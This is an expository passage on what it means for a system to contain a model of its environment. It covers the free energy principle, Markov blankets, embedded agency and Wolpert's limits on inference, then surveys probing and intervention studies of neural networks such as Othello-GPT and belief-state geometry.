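The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, makes a bolder claim about models. *Free energy* here is a quantity from statistics. Suppose a system has an approximate belief *q*(*z*) about a hidden state *z* and receives an observation *s*. Its free energy is

*F* = *D*(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *s*)) − ln *p*(*s*),

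where *D* measures how far the belief is from the correct posterior and is zero when they are equal. Adjusting *q* to reduce *F* therefore brings the belief closer to what Bayes' rule requires. Friston and his co-workers propose that everything that organizes itself and persists must reduce this quantity, and they apply the principle well beyond brains.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to how the theory draws the boundary between a system and its environment. In a network of variables, a *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that shields some of the others from the rest. Suppose a shopper knocks on a watermelon. Its ripeness affects the sound it makes, and the sound determines her verdict. The sound is the blanket here, because once we know it, learning how ripe the melon is tells us nothing more about her verdict. This blanket is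 a feature of our description of the situation, and it changes if we add that she also looks at the melon's colour, even though the melon is the same.

Bruineberg and colleagues call these *Pearl blankets*, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and think them useful and harmless. They use *Friston blankets* for what the free energy literature has turned them into, real boundaries between an organism and its surroundings. They see the same shift in talk about models. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a model to describe a system, or an animal uses one to infer the state of its surroundings. In "inference within a model", the system itself *is* a model of its environment, and its blanket is its physical edge. This second idea needs additional metaphysical assumptions, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the conclusions rest on those assumptions rather than on the mathematics.

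Commentators disagreed about how far this criticism should go. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't do what the theory requires of them. *There is no "inference within a model"* denies that either kind of blanket can settle where a mind ends. Seth and colleagues reply that a sharp distinction between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real ignores the positions in between.

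Like interpretation maps, some versions of the free energy principle map internal states to beliefs, and Virgo and colleagues began their 2025 work partly to find out what such a version means. The free energy principle assumes that the joint statistics of the system and its environment are stationary, and seems to derive the model from that assumption. In Virgo and colleagues' 2021 paper, the attributed model is separate from the actual environment, so it can be wrong. This seems an advantage, since a theory of belief should allow for false beliefs. Virgo and colleagues don't know whether the two approaches are related in any exact way.

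### Systems inside the environment they model

To apply an interpretation map, the observer still has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. Suppose we build a COUNTER that keeps its number by moving a peg along a board on the table. If we count the board as part of the device, the device stores the location of the light. If we count it as part of the environment, the model is outside the device, which only reads and moves the peg, even though the physical setup is the same.

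The boundary between a system and its environment becomes a bigger problem when the environment includes the system. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same materials, and there are no fixed channels through which it affects her.

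Emmy can't store an exact model of her environment. The model would have to include a model of her, which alone would be as big as she is. For finite systems, we can show this by counting. A complete copy needs a different internal state for every state of the whole world. If the system has *n* states, and the rest of the world can be in at least two states for each of them, the whole world has at least 2*n* states, too many for the system to copy. This argument fails if each state of the system occurs with only one state of the rest of the world. In normal running, the COUNTER and the light together pass through only four combined states, each with a different stored number, so the number is a complete copy of this very small world, including the COUNTER. If we add another light that moves independently, the COUNTER can no longer copy everything.

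The argument rules out a complete record of the world's state, but not knowledge of its laws. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still be unable to work out most of their consequences. Such an agent doesn't fit the Bayesian picture, in which a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

That picture also usually assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the reasoner starts with. Otherwise, the reasoner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI is therefore not among those it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness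 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats itself as outside an environment that can never overwrite its policy.

A model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still being built. If the builders deliberately deviate from any map they see, no map they see can be right.

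Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a general result of this kind. Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's configuration in each history, including the yes-or-no question it must answer. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device *weakly infers* a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ of Γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

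For example, we could give the COUNTER a knob for choosing a position and a lamp that comes on when the stored number matches that position. If we consider only histories of normal running, this device weakly infers the light's position at any chosen tick.

No device can weakly infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup for the question "Is your answer no?", but yes would be wrong because its answer would not be no, and no would be wrong because its answer would be no. More generally, Wolpert proves that for every device there is some two-valued quantity that it doesn't infer. This holds for any laws of physics and any amount of computing power, even if someone has programmed the correct answer into it. He concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present of a deterministic universe could predict its future without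 error.

Two devices can't both weakly infer each other either, if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. If they could, one device would have a setup under which its answer always matches the other's, and the other would have a setup under which its answer always differs. In a history with both setups, the answers would have to both match and differ. Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can give another any setup and infer its answer. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if some of their setups can't occur together. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates this result.

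These results limit universal predictors much more than ordinary models. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is a device that infers it. The quantity that a device cannot infer depends on the device's own answer, and the light's position does not depend on the COUNTER's answer.

### How much the observer decides

According to Virgo and colleagues, an observer makes three choices before attributing a model: what to treat as the system, what it is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. If the observer could choose anything, saying that a system has a model would be as empty as saying that a rock is running a chess program.

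McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give some reason to worry about this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They interpret a system as trying to maximize the probability that some success event happens at least once, in an environment that the observer also chooses. They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if the observer chooses an environment in which the event is equally likely whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal.

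In their framework, beliefs also depend on goals. Suppose a system is trying to open whichever of two boxes contains a coin, and never learns whether it has succeeded. The coin is in box A with probability 0.9 and in box B otherwise. The system opens A. An outside observer with the same information still thinks the coin was probably in A. But if it was, the system has already succeeded and nothing else it does matters, so it should now act as if the coin were in B. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*, because the belief attributed to the system changes as if the system had learned that it had not yet succeeded. They also show that the observer can describe the same case in a way that makes the belief follow the ordinary Bayesian rule.

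The system's dynamics still rule out some interpretations. If the light has five positions and flashes at one of them, no consistent interpretation can treat all four of the COUNTER's states as certain beliefs about the light's position. After four ticks without a flash, the COUNTER returns to the same number, but the light is at a different position. Whether an interpretation is consistent is a matter of fact, which we can check, at least in principle, by measuring how the system's states change. The observer chooses which interpretations to check and which of the consistent ones to use.

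Other evidence can narrow this choice. Virgo and colleagues suggest in a footnote to the 2021 paper that we might discover what a device's designer intended, or which interpretation evolution selected for. An engineer who built the COUNTER for a light that runs forwards has a good reason to reject the backwards interpretation, although the COUNTER's dynamics allow both. In their 2025 paper, Virgo and colleagues also consider removing the observer by studying every possible boundary and goal, by scoring the alternatives, or by defining the good set as the states in which an organism still exists.

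The claim that a system "has a model" is therefore incomplete on its own, though not arbitrary, because it depends on an observer. Someone who makes it should state the boundary, the goal and the interpretation map, and show that the attributed beliefs vary with the system's state. Even if the interpretation is consistent, the beliefs may be false or have no effect on behaviour. Wolpert makes a related point about meaning with the example of an encrypted video of a falling tree. He says that a scientist who watches the video but can't decrypt it has not observed the fall. The recording still depends on the tree, and someone with the key could learn from it what happened.

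## What decoding internal states can show

Researchers can record the activity inside a brain or a neural network, but like someone who has the encrypted video without the key, they have to work out whether it reveals anything about the environment. To do this, they usually train a *probe*, a simple function, to read one chosen feature of the environment off the system's internal state.

### Training a probe

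The internal state of a neural network is a long list of numbers, called activations, which the network computes layer by layer. Researchers run the network on many inputs and save the activations of one layer each time. They label each saved list with the true value of a feature, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. Then, without changing the network, they fit a function, called a probe, that predicts the labels from the activations. They test the probe on cases they held back, which rules out a table of labels like the one for Putnam's rock.

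A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the feature has several possible values, the probe computes one such sum for each value and picks the value with the largest sum. A non-linear probe is usually a small neural network with one or two layers.

A linear probe can read the light's position from the BUFFER. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the three stored readings from oldest to newest, with 1 for a flash and 0 for no flash. In normal running, the position is 3 − *a* − 2*b* − 3*c*.

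A linear probe can't read some features even when the internal state contains the information. When the COUNTER stores its number in two switches, as 00, 01, 10 and 11, a linear probe can read the number, but it can't tell whether the two switches agree, as they do at positions 0 and 3. For any choice of weights, the probe's outputs for 00 and 11 add up to the same total as its outputs for 01 and 10, so it can't give high values to the first pair and low values to the second. A small non-linear probe can do this easily.

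A decodability criterion therefore has to name a class of functions. A system meets it if some function in the class computes the feature from the internal state, to a stated accuracy, on cases not used to choose the function. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recalls a result from information theory that no internal state can carry more information about the environment than the system's input does. A network can, however, put that information into a form that is easier to read. The class matters because if we allowed every function as a probe, we could skip the network and decode the feature from its input.

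### Two routes from the world to the model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg base their definition of a world model on this method. The world *W* is whatever produces the data, and an observation function α turns it into the network's input *X*, as a camera turns a room into an image. The network turns *X* into an output *Y*. We split this computation at an internal state *Z*, so that *f*<sub>1</sub> maps *X* to *Z* and *f*<sub>2</sub> maps *Z* to *Y*. The model *M* is a simplified version of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan.

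In their diagram, two routes lead from *W* to *M*. The direct route is a function φ that simplifies the world, as a person does who looks at the robot and marks its place on the plan. The other route goes up from the world to the input, across to the internal state, and down to the model through a probe *g*. The network contains the model if both routes arrive at the same result for every state *w* of the world:

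φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(α(*w*))).

Without further restrictions, every network would meet this condition, because we could pick any *g* and define φ as whatever the longer route produces. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The class for *g* might contain only linear functions, or only functions that read a single neuron. For φ, they often have to settle for functions that a person can understand, and they admit this class is vague.

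One of their examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it turned out to indicate whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best purpose-built systems of the time. Here *M* is the writer's sentiment, φ is the judgement of a human reader, and *g* reads that one neuron.

The equation rarely holds exactly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate agreement, but warn that a network with an imperfect score may be mixing a model with unrelated rules of thumb.

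They add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. A model is *learned* if no function in a class comparable to the probe's can compute it directly from the input. It is *emergent* if no such function can compute it from the output. A network trained to sort reviews into positive and negative ones must contain their sentiment somewhere, so finding it there tells us nothing new. (A third condition, that the model be *causal*, concerns interventions.)

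The COUNTER's number is emergent, since an open or closed shutter doesn't distinguish positions 0, 1 and 3. Whether it is learned depends on what we count as the input. If the input is a single reading of the sensor at 0, the number is learned, because that reading can't distinguish positions 1, 2 and 3. If the input is the last three readings, the position can be computed from them as 3 − *a* − 2*b* − 3*c* before either device has done anything. The BUFFER then gets no credit for its state, which is just a copy of that input. This seems a little harsh, because a device that receives one reading at a time has to do something to keep the earlier ones.

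### What the input already contains

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take a more surprising case from the mathematician Floris Takens's work on dynamical systems. Suppose that *n* numbers describe the state of a smoothly changing system, and that an observer records only one number at each step. Takens proved that, under mild conditions on the measurement, windows of 2*n* + 1 successive records form a smooth, reversible copy of the system's dynamics. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and its velocity. One reading of the angle doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging, but five successive readings are enough to fix its whole state. Finding a copy of the full motion in a network trained to predict the next angle would therefore be less impressive than it looks, because writing five readings side by side also produces such a copy.

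The BUFFER is a discrete analogue of this construction. Each reading is only "flash" or "none", but three readings together identify one of four positions. Takens's formula doesn't give the number of readings the BUFFER needs, because a flash is not a smooth measurement. With ten positions and a flash at only one of them, a BUFFER would need nine readings.

Such a discovery can still be informative despite the theorem. The copy inside the window may be curved, so that a linear probe fails on the raw readings but succeeds on the network's activations. In that case the network has made the state easier to read, and the model counts as learned if only linear functions are allowed.

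Text poses a similar problem, because words for related things tend to occur together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough linear models of gender, countries and their capitals, and geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of the language model Llama-2. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg thought more work was needed before anyone called this a learned model.

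Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same kind of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark to static word vectors instead of Llama-2's activations, using their lists of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Each word has one static vector, computed in advance from the words it occurs with, and a name with several words gets the average of their vectors. The probes were scored by *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the static vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, while Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2.

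Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every set of vectors did poorly at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Barenholtz closed much of the remaining gap by using static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse places or people that share a name. These vectors matched Llama-2 on year of death and matched a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why such probes work. How often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places, and this is enough to arrange their vectors as a curved map.

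These results weaken the case that decodability shows anything richer than word associations, but they don't show that Llama-2 has no map. If decodability is the criterion, a list of static vectors also contains a rough map. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a different criterion. The "learned" condition is also hard to apply here. The input in these experiments is a name, and nobody can work out where a town is from the letters of its name. The network did learn the information from its training text, but it may have learned only which words go together.

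### Floors and ceilings

A raw score can mislead even for the shutter. The REFLEX registers only whether its sensor at 2 fires. A probe that reads this signal identifies the position correctly every time the sensor fires, and one time in three when it doesn't, by guessing among the other three positions. Overall it is right half the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3), twice as often as guessing among all four positions, even though the REFLEX does not infer the position.

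Garg proposes to measure every probe score against a *floor*, the best score obtainable from some simple part of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best score obtainable from the whole input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A decoder given only the latest sensor reading identifies the light's position with 50% accuracy, and one given the full history of readings reaches 100%. Decoding from the REFLEX's internal state also gives 50%, while decoding from the COUNTER's gives 100%.

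In Garg's main experiment, transformers estimated an effect from the results of several studies. To weight the studies correctly, they had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study, which they were never told. The floor for this hidden quantity was zero. When Garg changed the kind of data, the probe's *R*<sup>2</sup> fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, because the new data were less informative. The share recovered was 84% before and 85% after, so the network was still extracting about as much of the available information. Garg also revisited four influential probing studies of language models, on geography, the Othello board, truth and user demographics, and concluded that some of their claims hold up while the input text largely explains others.

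Comparing a network with its raw input can also help distinguish the features it has learned from those already easy to read in the input. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained probes on IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that simulate the Atari game Breakout. Linear probes read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both networks, but did equally well on the raw pixels (*R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.99). For the ball's horizontal position, they scored 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND, but −1.31 on the pixels, so only this feature looks learned. A score that far below zero suggests that the pixel probe overfitted its training frames, so a better probe might narrow the difference. In IRIS, the component that first compresses each image already gave 0.83, so the main network added little.

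Training a network to predict its environment also does not guarantee that probes can decode much about that environment from it. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained recurrent networks on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between pipes. The networks received distances to the nearest obstacles and learned to predict the next ones. After this training alone, probes decoded several features of the game no better than they did from an untrained network. Zahorodnii then added a linear probe's error to the quantity that training minimizes, to train the networks to make the bird's height, speed and angle easy to decode. Other features also became easier to decode, and predictions improved about as much as they would have from doubling the network's size. Decodable states seem to help with prediction here, but the original networks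 predicted without them.

### How much the probe learns by itself

Another worry is that the probe computes the answer itself instead of reading out what the system has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on both a real task and a *control task*. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

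| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but the large probe could memorize almost any assignment of tags. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective. In a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a non-linear probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

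Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Probes scored a little higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%. Accuracy alone suggests that the first layer represents grammar better, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read the identity of each word more easily from the first layer and use it as a shortcut.

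This explanation also exposes a weakness in the method. If the activations identify each word clearly, a random function of the word may be easy to read from them, so the probe may not be the only reason for a high control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, and questioned the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels.

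Control tasks are still in use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for judging probe accuracy, and researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a saved internal state would succeed. Transplants of states from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

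### The Othello board, relabelled

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known probing result about a world model in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares in the order of play. They gave it no information about the board, the two colours, or the rule that a move flips the opponent's discs when it traps them in a line. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. When they left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the trained network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games, so it wasn't simply recalling games it had seen.

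Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They chose these three labels because whether a square is occupied is already a linear function of the moves. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form.

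The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that the non-linear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The results from the untrained network are some evidence against this. The same type of probe had an error of at least 25.4% on that network, so it couldn't work out the board from just any encoding of the moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a stronger answer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same trained network and changed only the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes had been right about 75% of the time when the labels were black, white and empty, and were right 99.6% of the time with the new labels.

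The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Its colour depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match, which a linear probe can't compute, for the same reason it can't compute whether the COUNTER's two switches agree. The non-linear probe of 2022 may have needed to do little more than combine each disc's owner with whose turn it was.

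Under a strictly linear criterion, then, the network seemed not to represent the board in 2022 but was found to represent it in 2023, although the network itself had not changed. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers may be "projecting our preconceptions" when they choose a feature. They also imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The activation is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

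The freedom to choose features brings back part of the problem of unrestricted mappings. Researchers who tried thousands of relabellings would eventually find one that worked by accident. The risk is small here because "mine" and "yours" are simple labels that treat both players alike, and Nanda and colleagues tested them on 1,000 held-back games.

Later work treats the linear result as established. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that linear representations of the board appear even in networks with one layer and one attention head, and become clearer in deeper ones. But *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes don't reflect the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Even if probes succeed for all 64 squares, they don't show that the network's states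 are related to one another as the squares are.

### The shape of a set of beliefs

Researchers can also use a probe to look for representations of uncertainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated training sequences from hidden Markov models. Each has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols should update her beliefs about the hidden state by Bayes' rule, as Virgo and colleagues require of a reasoner.

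One simple process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If she sees a 1 and then a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Her prediction for the next symbol is still fifty-fifty, as it was at the start, but her belief about the stage has changed, and she will know exactly where the process is in its cycle once she sees that symbol.

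With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so fitting a linear map doesn't produce the fractal from arbitrary data. The fractal appeared gradually during training.

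The linear map is therefore an interpretation map, but here the researchers knew the process and could work out in advance which beliefs to look for.

Another process provides better evidence than Mess3 under the "emergent" condition. It emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about it, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the beliefs read from the transformer's activations closely matched those between the true beliefs (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.95), but not those between the predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that weren't necessary for predicting the next symbol. In Mess3, the distances between predictions matched as well. Since Mess3 has three symbols and three hidden states, the right predictions may already determine the belief, in which case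 learning the task would almost guarantee that the fractal appears.

For the same process, a linear probe of any single layer would have missed the beliefs, which were readable only from all the layers together. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer, built by hand to solve this task perfectly, that does not represent the beliefs linearly at all. A system can therefore succeed at the task without meeting the linear criterion.

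Their processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and they didn't test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. For natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network could only represent it in compressed form. Researchers have since looked for similar shapes in large pretrained models, as in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that groups of activations can fill out such a shape merely by covering different regions of some other variable. Only one of the candidates it found had support from both prediction and intervention.

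### Information that nothing reads

A linear probe reads the light's position from the IDLE COUNTER exactly as well as from the COUNTER, even though the number in the IDLE COUNTER doesn't affect its shutter. None of the safeguards changes this result. The probe works on held-back ticks and is too simple to track the light itself. The number can't be read from the shutter or from the current sensor signals, which are the same at positions 1 and 3.

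Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the same situation in a network whose internal state has two parts, *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub>. The model is in *Z*<sub>1</sub>, but the rest of the network uses only *Z*<sub>2</sub>. They think this could easily happen in practice, because a layer with thousands of activations allows so many linear functions that one may well correspond to some simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

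The order in which information becomes readable across a network's layers sometimes hints at whether the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer of the Othello network where the whole board first became readable with the layer where the correct legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the whole board. For those positions, the network can't have obtained its first correct list of moves from the complete board. They suggest that it relies on simpler rules late in the game, when there are fewer empty squares and each is more likely to be a legal move.

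A successful probe still shows that the information has survived the network's processing in a form that later parts of the network could use at once. This is because an artificial neuron, like the probe, begins by computing a weighted sum of activations. In the IDLE COUNTER, an engineer would only have to add a wire to use the number. The probe doesn't show whether that wire is already there. To find out, someone has to change the number and see whether the shutter's behavior changes.

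## What intervening on internal states can show

Suppose that at tick 5, when the light is at 1, an engineer puts each of three devices into the state that stands for position 2. In the COUNTER and the IDLE COUNTER, she changes the stored number from 1 to 2. In the BUFFER, she changes the readings from "none, flash, none" to "flash, none, none". She leaves the light alone. Under the counterfactual criterion, a device contains a model of the light's position if its shutter now does what it normally does when the light is at 2.

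| Tick | Light | Normal shutter for a light at 2 at tick 5 | Shutter under COUNTER and BUFFER | Shutter under IDLE COUNTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | open | open | closed |
| 6 | 2 | closed | closed | open |
| 7 | 3 | closed | closed | closed |
| 8 | 0 | closed | closed | closed |
| 9 | 1 | open | closed | closed |

The COUNTER and the BUFFER behave as if the light had been at 2, until the real flash at tick 8 corrects them. The IDLE COUNTER keeps following the real light, even though a probe would read its number as 2. The test therefore reveals the missing wire, which decoding could not detect.

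The criterion compares the edited device's behaviour with its normal behaviour, not with what would happen if someone moved the light, so the COUNTER passes even though it does not detect when the light skips a position.

An edit can also fail to show a causal role that exists, so a successful edit is better evidence than a failed one. If the engineer changes the COUNTER's number from 3 to 0 at tick 7, the flash at tick 8 would have set it to 0 anyway, and the shutter opens at the usual times. In the BUFFER, she might add a flash in the oldest place at tick 5 and forget to remove the one in the middle. The readings are then "flash, flash, none", which never occurs in normal running, but the shutter still opens at the usual times.

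### Complete and partial causal roles

In the notation of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the later part of a network, *f*<sub>2</sub>, turns the internal state *Z* into the output *Y*, and the probe *g* reads the model *M* from *Z*. They call the model *causally complete* if a function φ<sub>2</sub> can compute the output from the model alone, so that

φ<sub>2</sub>(*g*(*z*)) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*).

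The COUNTER's number is causally complete, because the shutter is open when the number is 2 and closed otherwise. We can therefore describe what the device does entirely in terms of the light's position and predict the effect of any change to the number.

Whether the equation holds depends on which internal states we check. The IDLE COUNTER's internal state is its number and the signal from the sensor at 2. In normal running, the number is 2 exactly when that sensor fires, so the number predicts the shutter perfectly and the equation holds. The equation fails only for combinations that don't normally occur, such as the number being 2 when the sensor isn't firing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest testing causal claims on internal states that no ordinary input produces, as an intervention does.

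They doubt that anyone will find a causally complete model in ChatGPT, though it may be possible in networks trained on small artificial tasks. Their weaker condition concerns one aspect *A* of the output, which a function *h* extracts from *Y*. The model is *causal* if

φ<sub>2</sub>(*g*(*z*)) = *h*(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*)),

provided that the aspect varies from one input to another.

The neuron that tracks whether an Amazon review is positive meets this weaker condition. When Radford and his co-workers fixed its value at zero while the network was writing, the network produced text that people judged to be negative, and when they fixed it at one, the text was positive. Here *A* is the sentiment of the text and *h* is the readers' judgement. The neuron isn't causally complete, because the sentiment of a review doesn't determine its next character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention a later paper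 that questioned the neuron's part in prediction, but they find that paper's results unclear.

A model may have a causal role only in some contexts. Some researchers call such a model *local*. Their example is a language model that tracked the state of a small imaginary world while reading about actions in it. There was no evidence that the same internal states mattered when it read about anything else. The researchers speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If so, we can infer little about other contexts from an edit that works in one.

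### Editing the Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether their Othello network uses the board that probes can read from its activations. They wanted to change one square in the network's internal state, for example from white to black, without changing the list of moves in its input. They adjusted the activations in small steps, each bringing the probe's reading closer to the board they wanted.

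One such edit was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the square's original colour, apparently using information the edit had not changed. The COUNTER's flash undoes some edits in a similar way. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer from a chosen one onwards, and got the best results when they edited five layers.

"Emergent World Representations" describes edits to the internal activations of a network trained to predict legal Othello moves. Each edit changed the board position that the activations represented. To score an edit, the experimenters took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On 1,000 positions that no legal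 game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions. The network had never seen a game that led to such a position, so it can't have been recalling the right moves from training.

These results are convincing partly because the researchers trained the probe to read boards, not to produce particular moves after an edit. If the network had not used the information that the probe reads, changing that information should not have produced the right moves.

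Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. For each square, their linear probe gives separate directions in activation space for "mine", "yours" and "empty". To change a square, they added a multiple of the corresponding direction at every layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the edit reduced the errors per position from 2.723 to 0.10. When they removed a disc, it reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The network's activations also encode which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486, so this feature affects the predicted moves too, though less reliably.

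The edits show that the network's representation of the board influences its moves, but they don't rule out other ways of finding those moves. Edits to 1,000 late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, even though the legal moves in such positions are often readable before the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses simpler rules late in the game. These might be local rules that check whether a square is empty and something about its surroundings, such as whether the player's own discs enclose it. The network might run these rules separately from the board representation, or use them in early layers to guess the moves and then correct the guesses with the board.

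Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take these findings and another study of the same network as signs that it uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its board. The board therefore seems to affect the predicted moves without fully determining them. To show that the board fully determines the moves, researchers would have to keep it fixed, vary everything else in the activations, and find that the moves stayed the same.

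Edits can also show what a network uses the board for. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random legal moves, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy.

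### Swapping parts of two runs

*Causal abstraction* defines what it means for a network to follow a whole algorithm, with particular intermediate steps. It resembles the homomorphism condition, with interventions in place of steps in time. If we intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, we should get the same answer as if we had translated first and made the matching intervention on the algorithm.

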